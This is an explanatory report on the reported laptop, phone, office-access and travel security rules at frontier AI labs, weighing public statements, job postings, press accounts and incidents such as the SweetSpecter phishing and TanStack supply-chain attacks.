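# Reported device and travel rules for employees at frontier AI labs

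## What the rules protect and how outsiders learn about them

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like other employers that hold confidential information, they set rules for the computers and phones their staff use for work, and they review some staff travel. They publish few of these rules, so outsiders learn about them from security reports, job postings, company notices, court filings and former employees' accounts. These sources differ widely in what they can prove.

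The threat behind the rules appears to be growing. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. The investigation found that spies from China, Russia and Persian Gulf states were targeting the leading US AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that corporate competitors were after the same secrets. The labs have responded by hiring counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had taken on 33 people for this work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, November 2026).

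### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief who runs the model on outside computers escapes the company's monitoring and safeguards. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of security and deployment protections that Anthropic switched on in May 2025.

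Weights are easier to protect because they are very large files that can stay on servers. A 2024 report from RAND, a nonprofit research organization, set out five levels of security for weights, and from the second level upward no weights are stored on laptops. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environment where it keeps the weights. It expects these limits will eventually make it very hard for a thief to move such large files out before someone notices, but in May 2025 it called them preliminary.

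Research secrets are harder to confine. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND work to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. This knowledge is found in code on developers' hard drives, in documents and chat messages, and in people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The insights are also worth a great deal, since about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

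Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterward, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A researcher's laptop or phone can therefore be worth stealing even if it has never held any weights.

### From one device to internal systems

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that in May 2024 another organization's security team warned the company about SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based adversary that was emailing malicious attachments to some OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of plausible ChatGPT error messages while a hidden program installed itself. The program could run commands on the machine, take screenshots and copy out data.

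The security company Proofpoint had analyzed the same campaign. Its *Security Brief* puts the number of targets at fewer than ten, all apparently connected to a single leading US AI organization, which Proofpoint did not name. Its analysts thought the senders probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but could not tie the campaign to a state objective with high confidence. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) notes that China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations of hacking.

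OpenAI says the attempt failed because existing controls kept the emails out of corporate accounts. If an employee had opened the attachment on a work laptop, the attackers would have controlled a machine that was probably already signed in to company systems. They could have used that access directly or copied the employee's credentials, such as passwords, keys and login tokens. With those credentials, they could have opened anything the employee could, including code repositories, shared documents and chat, and searched there for credentials to other systems. If they wanted research secrets, they might have found them there without needing further access.

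Anthropic also restricts access to its model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls make one stolen account less likely to expose the weights. Anthropic still lists employee devices first among six routes of attack, in the group that covers an intruder's initial entry.

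In 2026, malware in TanStack, a common open-source software library, reached two employee devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how attackers accessed a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open and stole some credentials from them. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace the certificates. It found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property.

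### Why trips matter

Travel takes a device away from the locks, guards and colleagues that protect it in the office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe laptop thefts in public places, break-ins at employees' homes, and officials who get into travelers' devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection. Capable intelligence services can also reach equipment left in a hotel room. Disk encryption helps, but someone who handles the machine may still be able to plant hardware or software on it and collect the data later.

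Travelers also know secrets that are not stored on their devices. An intelligence officer can use a friendly technical conversation at a conference dinner to draw out sensitive details, a method known as elicitation, and the researcher may never realize it. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and do not always know which details their employer considers protected. The 20 experts whom RAND consulted for the 2026 report consistently ranked the recruitment and manipulation of people as the most serious category of threat. Device settings do little to prevent this, but a lab that knows about a trip in advance can at least brief the traveler or advise against going.

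### Three kinds of rule

Managing company devices is the most familiar of the three. A managed device is a computer or phone whose settings and software the employer controls remotely. The employer can require encryption and a screen lock, enforce updates, and erase a lost phone. Two stricter measures build on this control. Application allowlisting lets a computer run only programs the company has approved in advance, so an unfamiliar program like the one in the SweetSpecter attachment should not start. Device trust grants access to company systems only from a recognized device that is in good condition and tied to the right person, so a stolen password does not work from the thief's own computer.

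Limits on personal devices cover the computers and phones that employees own, whether or not the company allows those devices to access its systems. A lab might allow work email on a private phone under certain conditions, or bar private machines from research work. In the strictest workplaces, employees leave their phones and smartwatches in storage outside the room. Some of the SweetSpecter emails went to mailboxes that OpenAI did not run, which shows why personal devices matter to an employer.

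Travel rules may require approval before a trip, ban some destinations, and limit what equipment employees take or which systems they can reach while away. A high-risk destination is a country where an employer or government expects travelers or their devices to be targeted. For trips there, the employer may issue a loaner device, a computer or phone with little data on it, which staff wipe or inspect afterward. Security teams may also check travel records for insider risk, alongside building-entry logs and other signs of unusual behavior. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks information, willingly or under pressure.

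Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place these measures on a five-level scale, with each level matched to a stronger kind of attacker. Level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professional hackers, includes remote management of devices. Level 3 bans personal devices for AI research to protect against organized criminals and insiders. Level 4 requires approval for international travel to protect against the ordinary operations of leading state services, and level 5 bars some staff from traveling to certain places at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not tell labs which level to adopt, but they say most frontier developers "might already" have the lower-level measures in place. This expectation does not prove what any one lab does, but it is a sensible starting point. Managed devices are likely almost everywhere, a full ban on personal devices is less certain, and a strict travel rule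 should not be assumed without separate evidence.

US defense contractors serve as a comparison because the government publishes many of the rules they must follow. This report uses two terms from those rules. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that rules require holders to protect. A cleared contractor is a company that the government has approved to handle classified information, with employees who hold security clearances.

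### A scale for the evidence

The letters in the table label public evidence by its source. They don't measure how informative the evidence is, since an outsider can learn more from a detailed press account than from a vague company promise.

| Grade | What is public | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The company states a practice | The company says it had the measure on that date | Which staff and devices it covers, and how well it works |
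| (b) | The company promises a practice | An intention that outsiders can check later | Whether the company followed through |
| (c) | A job posting describes a duty or a desired skill | A program exists, or the company is building one | What the program requires or forbids |
| (d) | Named or unnamed people tell a reporter | How a rule or a lapse looked from inside | How much those people saw, and whether it is still true |
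| (e) | Nothing is public | Nothing about the rule either way | Whether the rule exists |

A statement of practice is usually the best evidence available, because the company knows its own systems and takes a risk if it misdescribes them. But a company can truthfully describe a control that some of its machines still lack. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put application allowlisting in place, and in the same document it listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the two affected devices had not yet received settings that would have blocked the malicious download, which the company was introducing in phases.

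Outsiders can check a lab's promises when they are specific. In its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic anticipated that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security, and in 2025 it reported that the actual share was 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. Under the same standard, Anthropic also expects to use some combination of physical security, encryption and access management, which is too vague for anyone to find the company in breach.

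The detail in job postings tends to mislead. A posting for a travel security manager shows that the lab has a travel program or is building one, but not which countries are off limits, whether employees need permission or only receive a briefing, or whether the rule covers private holidays. A skill listed as desired is weaker evidence than a listed duty, since a company may ask for experience with a product it does not yet use. Similarly, Anthropic's 33 new counterintelligence hires show that the company is spending money on the problem, but not what other employees may carry through an airport.

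Accounts given to reporters can supply what companies leave out, especially whether employees follow the rules. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five unnamed people who said that some staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The article was published after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Five sources are better than one, but readers cannot tell how much each of them saw firsthand, and a practice from 2022 may have ended long ago. A named source is easier to assess because others can ask what job the person held and when.

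### Why labs say little

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that a list of approved software, exempt staff or restricted countries would help an attacker find a gap or invent a request that sounds routine. Labs may also hesitate to name restricted countries where their employees have families, or to publish a standard that critics could quote after a breach. Some omissions have more ordinary causes. In 2025, Anthropic summarized many of its measures only briefly, to save space and because security professionals already know them. The measures it did describe came from a set of more than 100 new controls.

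If a document doesn't mention a rule, the company may therefore have a strict one or none. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections mainly against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle model weights. It left out of scope state attackers who target the company specifically and insiders who have such access or can request it. Travel rules are largely a defense against foreign states, so their absence from the document describing these protections is little evidence of whether Anthropic has them.

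An omission means more when the company had an obvious occasion to address the subject. OpenAI said in 2024 that the SweetSpecter emails went to both personal and corporate accounts, and that its controls had kept them out of the corporate ones. Further on it said, more loosely, that its systems had blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes". Neither statement suggests that anyone opened the attachment at home, but both leave unclear whether OpenAI could see what happened in the personal accounts, and whether it had any rule about reading private mail on a work laptop.

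## Company laptops and phones

Anthropic has given the fullest recent account of how a frontier AI lab controls its employees' computers. It published its plans in October 2024, reported in May 2025 that it had carried out many of them, and has since added details in two risk reports and a job posting. OpenAI has described its security mostly in general terms. Google explained its device controls in detail years ago, but that account covers the whole company and predates Google DeepMind in its present form.

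### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists the company's October 2024 plans for meeting the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. It intended to enforce application allowlisting on "every endpoint", a security term for laptops, phones and other devices that people use directly. Employees would go through a strict approval process to install a program. Device management software would keep every device up to date, and Anthropic would restrict the access of any device that missed critical updates until they were installed. The company also planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers and to supply peripherals from secure sources, since attackers can use a tampered cable or keyboard to compromise a computer.

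By May 2025, Anthropic said it was doing much of this. In its ASL-3 report, it listed allowlisting, managed laptop configurations, device health monitoring, device authorization and hardware security keys among the measures it had implemented, and said that it bought hardware from a restricted list of vendors. It did not repeat the phrase "every endpoint" or confirm that out-of-date devices lose access. The ASL-2 standard, which covered Anthropic's earlier models, already called for disk encryption, procedures for lost and stolen devices, and access from approved devices. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic described allowlisting as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations.

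Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, says that only pre-approved software can run on employee devices and that only approved devices managed by Anthropic can sign in to systems containing model weights. The sign-in rule does not cover most of what an employee opens in a day, such as email, chat and shared documents, because these are not on those systems.

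For everything else, the best evidence is Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), an August job posting that includes the sentence "We keep company access on devices we manage." Because the sentence describes current practice, it deserves nearly the weight of a formal statement. But one of the job's duties is to "extend" the controls that tie company systems to managed devices and to the right person, which suggests that the controls do not yet cover everything. It seems that managed devices are the rule at Anthropic and that the company is still closing gaps.

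| Control at Anthropic | Latest public statement | Grade | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application allowlisting on employee devices | In place, February 2026 | (a) | How many exceptions exist, and whether phones count |
| Sign-in to systems with model weights only from approved managed devices | In place, February 2026 | (a) | What a device needs for approval |
| Other company access only from managed devices | Described as current practice in a job posting, August 2026 | (a), with the caution due to a posting | Which systems are still outside the rule |
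| Managed laptop settings and device health monitoring | In place, May 2025 | (a) | Which settings, and what happens to a device that fails a check |
| Hardware from vetted suppliers | In place, May 2025 | (a) | Whether this includes phones and peripherals |
| Restricted access for devices that miss critical updates | Planned, October 2024 | (b) | Whether Anthropic enforces it |
| Exceptions to the rules that expire | A duty for a new engineer, August 2026 | (c) | Whether such a system already works |

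### From opening the laptop to reaching a server

Anthropic has not published a step-by-step description of how these controls work together, but its statements and the way such products normally work allow a fairly good reconstruction.

By the time an employee opens a company laptop, device management software has already applied the company's settings. Security programs run in the background. One of them, endpoint detection and response, records what other programs do and looks for behavior typical of an attack. Health monitoring typically checks that the disk is encrypted, the operating system is current and the security programs are running. The employee doesn't have to do anything for this to work and may notice only that some settings are locked.

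If the employee then downloads a program that nobody at the company has approved, the allowlisting software checks it against a list of permitted programs before it can start. The software can identify the program by its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, or by its developer's digital signature. If the program matches nothing on the list, it does not start. The employee can ask for approval, and a reviewer may add the program to the list or grant an exception. Anthropic's 2026 posting lists work on software security reviews, on "exception and expiry workflows", and on using the company's AI model, Claude, to help sort the queue of requests. Without an expiry date, an exception needed for one week can stay open for years. Anthropic has not disclosed who makes these decisions, how long they take or how many exceptions are active.

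Allowlisting controls which programs start, but an approved program can still run harmful instructions. This limit especially affects software developers, who need tools such as Python that execute whatever script they receive, and who constantly download code libraries that those tools load. The TanStack malware that reached two OpenAI devices in 2026 traveled in such a library, so a list of approved programs alone would probably not have stopped it. AI coding agents make the problem larger because they write and run new scripts all day. Browser extensions pose the same problem because they run inside an approved browser, and Anthropic's posting gives the new engineer responsibility for those as well.

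Anthropic's claims reflect this limit to different degrees. In May 2025 it said that allowlisting and endpoint detection together block "less sophisticated malware". In February 2026 it said that allowlisting can block malware and unauthorized code however they arrive on the system. The later statement is true of a separate malicious program, whether it comes by email or on a USB drive, but it does not replace the earlier, more modest one.

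When an employee opens an internal service, it sends them to a central login page. They confirm their identity with a hardware security key, a small physical device that responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can use. The access system must also identify the laptop. Systems of this kind usually do this with a secret that is stored in the laptop's security chip and is hard to copy to another machine. The access system can then run its device trust checks and confirm that the employee's role permits the request. Anthropic has disclosed that it uses role-based access and "context-aware" controls, a general term for checks that consider circumstances such as the state of the device.

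A successful login leaves a token on the laptop so that the employee doesn't have to keep logging in. Malware often tries to steal these tokens, because a thief who copies one may not need the password or the security key. Anthropic says it requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen token works. It also rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, so the token should be useless on the attacker's own computers.

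These checks are much weaker against an attacker who works through the employee's own laptop, because the requests come from the right person's approved device, possibly on an approved network. The second person's approval and the limits on outgoing data still protect the model weights, but a researcher's notes and code have less protection of that kind.

### Phones

There is much less evidence about phones. Anthropic counts them among the employee devices that attackers might compromise, and its 2026 posting describes the corporate security team as protecting employees' "laptops and phones". But the engineer's main duty is to secure macOS, Windows, Linux and ChromeOS, which phones don't usually run. The posting lists mobile security experience only as a preferred qualification, which is weak evidence that the company already has a mobile security program.

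Anthropic's public statements also leave it unclear how the allowlisting rule applies to phones. The February 2026 wording covers "employee devices" without exception. An employer would normally enforce such a rule on a phone by restricting which apps the owner can install, and many companies do this only for work apps. Anthropic may control its phones as strictly as its laptops, or it may give phones less access.

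### Which attackers the controls are meant to stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, including its device controls, are meant to stop state-sponsored programs only when those programs use broad techniques that don't target the company specifically. The protections are also not meant to stop roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

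The commitment excludes employees Anthropic calls "sophisticated insiders", a term the company defines by access to the weights rather than by skill. A researcher with no hacking skill is therefore excluded if their job gives them a way to the weights.

Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then the policy had left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasoning. ASL-3 mainly addresses the danger that many people might use an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get such a model by tricking the public version into dropping its safeguards than by theft, and judged that the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much.

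That argument is reasonable for the danger it addresses, but it is weaker against a foreign government that wants the model for itself, because one theft would be enough. By February 2026 Anthropic was also giving another reason, that protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would need security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This admission is more useful because it concerns what the company was able to do rather than what the models required.

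Anthropic therefore makes no public promise that its device controls would protect laptops against the intelligence services now reported to be targeting AI labs. The controls should still make such an attack slower and more expensive.

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar outside estimate for the industry. It puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, one level below that meant to protect against leading state intelligence services. The estimate is for companies in general and doesn't show which device rules any one of them has.

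### What changed at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind the ASL standards, in February 2026. The older policy named application allowlisting among the measures Anthropic expected to use. The company later decided that lists of required controls were too rigid and dropped them. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, it promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections but says the specifics may change. Anthropic could therefore replace allowlisting and still keep its promise as long as the protections as a whole stayed at least as strong, which the company itself would judge.

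In return, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. When a report describes a protection, the company must either keep to that description or disclose noteworthy changes and deviations, usually in a later report. The February statement about allowlisting is therefore more valuable than an ordinary one-time description, because the policy would require Anthropic to tell the public if it abandoned the control.

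*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, lists the same ten controls as in February, including allowlisting and device authorization. The excluded attackers are also the same, and Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, whereas in February it marked a redaction on only one, the rule that a second person must approve access. The public description of the device rules may therefore be incomplete. If the six caveats were spread at random across the ten controls, which they presumably were not, there would be an 87% chance that at least one concerned allowlisting or device authorization.

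Few outsiders can learn what Anthropic redacts from its Risk Reports. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and the rest of the company's regularly cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the protections work. The policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report is heavily redacted and covers models that can automate AI research to a specified degree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a full review.

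The commentary also describes an incident that device rules would not have prevented, because the access came through a vendor's systems. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and got a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody obtained the weights.

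Anthropic's plans point toward stricter separation. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also built prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security and tested how much the security would reduce productivity. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. If research ever moved onto such networks, a compromised everyday laptop would be much less useful to an attacker. For now this is a promise, grade (b), and Anthropic does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments.

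### OpenAI

OpenAI's recent policy documents contain little about employee devices. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists tighter access controls, stronger separation of sensitive environments, more monitoring, and security for the company's software and hardware supply chains. It also describes measures against insider risk but names no rule for staff laptops or phones.

OpenAI has a separate security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its program of partnerships with governments. It cites "hardware-backed security" and "zero-trust architecture", and says that no one gets access to OpenAI's systems, models or intellectual property without its direct approval. A zero-trust system checks each request, even one from inside the office network, usually by looking at both the person and the device. The statement is therefore grade (a) evidence that OpenAI uses an approach in which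 device checks are normal. OpenAI has not said what its devices must do to pass. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, also covered employee devices only in general terms.

The most concrete evidence comes from the TanStack incident, which happened while OpenAI was still rolling out protective settings to employee devices. Such a rollout requires central management, so the incident confirms that OpenAI has managed devices. It does not show whether OpenAI uses application allowlisting or whether employees can reach some systems from unmanaged devices.

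This doesn't show that OpenAI's rules are weaker than Anthropic's, because neither the 2026 action plan nor the partnership statement was an obvious place to describe laptop settings. OpenAI wrote the plan mainly to explain how it would give defenders access to AI for cybersecurity, and the statement is a short document for governments.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

In 2014, Google engineers began publishing papers about BeyondCorp, the access system Google built for its own staff. Only managed devices could open corporate applications. Google kept an inventory of these devices and gave each one a certificate to identify it. The system assigned each device a level of trust, which it could lower if, for example, the device lacked recent security updates. Employees got no extra access from being in a Google office. Many later zero-trust systems follow the same idea.

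These papers explain the mechanism better than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has published, but they are weaker as evidence about Google DeepMind today. They are grade (a) evidence for Google at the time they were written, and a research division of the company probably works under similar rules. However, they cover ordinary corporate access and are now many years old. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches increasingly dangerous model capabilities with levels of protection against weight theft, using RAND's scale as a reference. A level on that scale leaves the company considerable freedom in how to secure a researcher's laptop.

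Like Google, Microsoft sells device management software. It has described how it uses its own product, Intune, to enroll employees' devices and check their health before they can reach company resources. That description covers Microsoft as a whole and does not establish whether the teams that train its most capable models work under additional rules.

Meta and xAI have published broader aims. In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta said it would limit access to high-risk models to a core research team and protect those models against hacking and theft. The same year, xAI said its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Anthropic sets a similar limit for ASL-3. These statements describe results that a company could pursue with very different rules for laptops and phones, so they don't show whether either company uses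 allowlisting.

### What the law makes labs publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. A developer might include its rules for employee devices, since these are one route to the weights, but the law does not require this. Developers may also redact details to protect their cybersecurity.

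Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Those plans are in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which includes a section on protecting model weights and is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers face financial penalties if they break the commitments in their frameworks. This would cover a device rule in the compliance framework, but not one that appears only in a job posting or a voluntary policy.

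SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, even outside the framework, unless the statements are made in good faith. A company that knowingly lied about running only approved software on its devices might therefore be breaking the law. This is another reason to trust companies' statements about what they currently do more than their promises.

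The law's reporting duty is unlikely to reveal much about laptops. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Developers would not normally have to report a stolen laptop or malware that copies research code.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California, New York lets developers choose their security measures, and neither state prescribes settings for employee devices.

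The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to doing so. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and has an appendix of security measures. Signatories agree to limit the sharing of devices and accounts, require more than a password at login, apply zero-trust principles, install updates regularly and adopt policies on removable media such as USB drives. The code does not specifically require application allowlisting, however, and signatories may choose other measures that achieve the same objectives.

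Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A signature is grade (b) evidence that a company intends to follow these practices. Signatories send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They are only required to publish summaries, and only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may not see how a company follows the practices.

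## Personal devices, offices and public places

Anthropic has made the clearest recent statement of any frontier AI lab on whether staff may work from their own devices, though the statement does not rule out employee-owned phones. No lab appears to have published a rule on carrying phones into sensitive rooms. What outsiders know about office access comes mostly from press accounts of OpenAI, and what they know about behavior in public comes mostly from one newspaper story.

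| Company | Company systems from a personal device | Personal phone in sensitive rooms | Screens and papers in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only if the company manages the device, with some gaps (a) | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Unknown, but staff may not take documents outside company systems (a) | Unknown | Probably privacy screens on public transit (d) |
| Google DeepMind | Probably only from managed devices, judging by Google's older papers (a) | Unknown | Unknown |
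| Microsoft | From enrolled devices or through a virtual desktop, for the company as a whole (a) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown, but other staff cannot enter the superintelligence lab's building (d) | Unknown |
| xAI | Some workers used their own computers in 2025 (d) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Job candidates had to leave phones outside in 2025 (d) | Unknown |

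"Unknown" means that the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Three ways to treat a personal device

An employer worried about employees' personal phones and computers can ban the devices, enroll them in device management, or allow them while keeping work data separate from everything else.

A lab can ban personal devices from company systems, using device trust checks at login, or from rooms, which requires lockers, guards or detectors. It can have one ban without the other. An employee whose personal phone cannot open company email could still photograph a whiteboard with it, and an employee who has to leave the phone in a locker might read company email on it at lunch.

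An employee who enrolls a personal phone lets the company's management software control some of its settings, as it would on a company device. With full enrollment, the employer can often see which apps the owner has installed and erase the entire phone, including family photos. Many employees dislike this, which is one reason some companies hand out work phones instead.

With separation, the employer controls only the part of the device that holds work data. Android phones can keep company apps in a work profile, apart from personal apps, and iPhones can similarly separate work data and encrypt it with its own keys. The employer can stop staff from copying text from work email into a private app, and can delete the work data when someone leaves, but cannot see the personal part of the device. On a computer, a virtual desktop provides similar separation by running programs on a company server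 and sending only an image of them to the employee's screen. Microsoft has described offering virtual desktops to its own staff on devices it does not manage.

Separation works well against carelessness and lost phones. It is much weaker against spyware that controls the phone's operating system, because the spyware can read whatever the owner reads in either compartment. Enrollment helps somewhat, since prompt updates close known flaws. Only a ban, which RAND's scale includes from level 3, prevents attackers from using the device to reach company systems, but it is also the most inconvenient option for staff.

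### Reaching company systems from a private device

According to Anthropic's 2026 job posting, company access is limited to devices the company manages. This rules out an ordinary private laptop, but not a private phone that the employee has enrolled in the company's device management. It might even allow a phone on which Anthropic manages only a work compartment. The posting is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic bans personal devices for company access.

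OpenAI's revised Raising Concerns Policy, released in January 2026, mainly protects employees who report problems, but it also includes rules about where information may go (OpenAI, 2026). Its list of misconduct includes bypassing access controls, using unapproved communication channels, and taking company documents outside OpenAI's IT system, unless the law protects the employee who does so. An engineer who forwarded a design document to a private email account would probably break these rules. But if OpenAI enrolls private phones, a document opened on one may never have left the company's IT system. OpenAI doesn't state in the policy whether it enrolls them.

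The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology offline, but two retellings of that report differ on how much. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes isolated computers kept off the internet and a "deny-by-default" policy under which nothing reaches an outside network without explicit approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes internal systems in general as offline unless someone approves a connection.

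A phone cannot reach a computer that has no network connection, but a deny-by-default policy may leave a system on the company's internal network and block only its connection to the outside. Employees could still open that system from an approved laptop, and the login checks would determine whether they could also use a private one. OpenAI probably uses both measures, isolating a small core of systems and preventing a much larger set from freely sending data out.

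Research notes may have had less protection. Five people interviewed for the AsiaOne story said OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, which hosts code, and Slack, a workplace chat service. People can open both on a phone unless their employer checks devices at login. OpenAI and one of the five said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, but neither said which devices employees may use for other work.

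### Tracking software on workers' own computers

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told its AI tutors, who write and grade the examples used to train its chatbot, Grok, to install a commercial time-tracking program called Hubstaff. Those without a company laptop were told to install it on their own computers. At least some tutors were therefore doing xAI's work on personal devices. For most other labs, public sources are less clear about whether people do this.

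xAI's stated reasons were mostly about management. It wanted a clearer view of the tutors' daily work and a better match between their time and the company's priorities. The software was to record which websites and applications they used during working hours. Such a record has some security value, since it might show a tutor uploading company material to a private account. But a time tracker does not encrypt the disk, install updates or keep malware out, so it cannot replace device management. It can also create a new risk, because another company may end up holding a detailed record of the work.

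Some tutors objected that xAI was presenting surveillance as a productivity tool. The objection is stronger for a private computer than for a company laptop, because the owner may also use it for banking, medical appointments or job hunting, and may share it with other people in the household. Recording only during working hours limits the intrusion, but tutors have to trust that the company has configured the program that way and that the timer stops when they finish work.

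After Business Insider asked about the policy, xAI told tutors who had already requested a company laptop that they could wait for it before installing the program. This addressed those tutors' objection but did not withdraw the tracking requirement. The report covers only tutors, so it is weak evidence about the computers of xAI's engineers, who are much more likely to have access to model weights.

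### Who may enter the room

OpenAI began limiting knowledge of its projects to selected staff in the summer of 2024, a practice it called "information tenting", according to McKay's retelling of the Financial Times report. While the company was developing the reasoning model later released as o1, code-named Strawberry, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. Some areas also required a fingerprint scan.

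The Financial Times linked a further tightening to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on a better one's answers. Office security such as fingerprint scanners does little against distillation, which requires only the public product's answers, but the release may have made OpenAI more worried about theft in general. OpenAI denied that it was reacting to any particular incident. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy.

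Some employees found the early version of tenting hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, and OpenAI later refined the system. All-or-nothing access also has a security weakness, because although fewer people know about a project, each of them can still leak all of it.

The *Financial Times* reported on the subject again in November 2026. As Constantin retells it, OpenAI now closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and it keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. The word "tented" suggests that OpenAI physically separates its project compartments so that people outside a project cannot overhear the team or see its screens. Turnstiles, unlike fingerprint scanners alone, make it harder for a second person to follow a colleague in. Separate meeting areas let employees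 receive guests without leading them past research teams.

These measures control who enters, but they do not show what a person may carry. An employee who passes the fingerprint check could walk in with a phone recording in a pocket unless another rule forbids it.

Separating projects within the office also protects less if the same information is available on the network. The five people in AsiaOne's story said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. A researcher who could not join a conversation about a project might therefore have been able to read its code. The repository's density and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

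OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI tightly restricted a few projects, such as Strawberry, and left much other valuable work open to most technical staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) repeats the claims about the repository but relies on the same five people, so it adds no independent support. It also notes that fairly open research practices help the labs recruit and encourage creative work, which may explain why OpenAI did not restrict access to everything.

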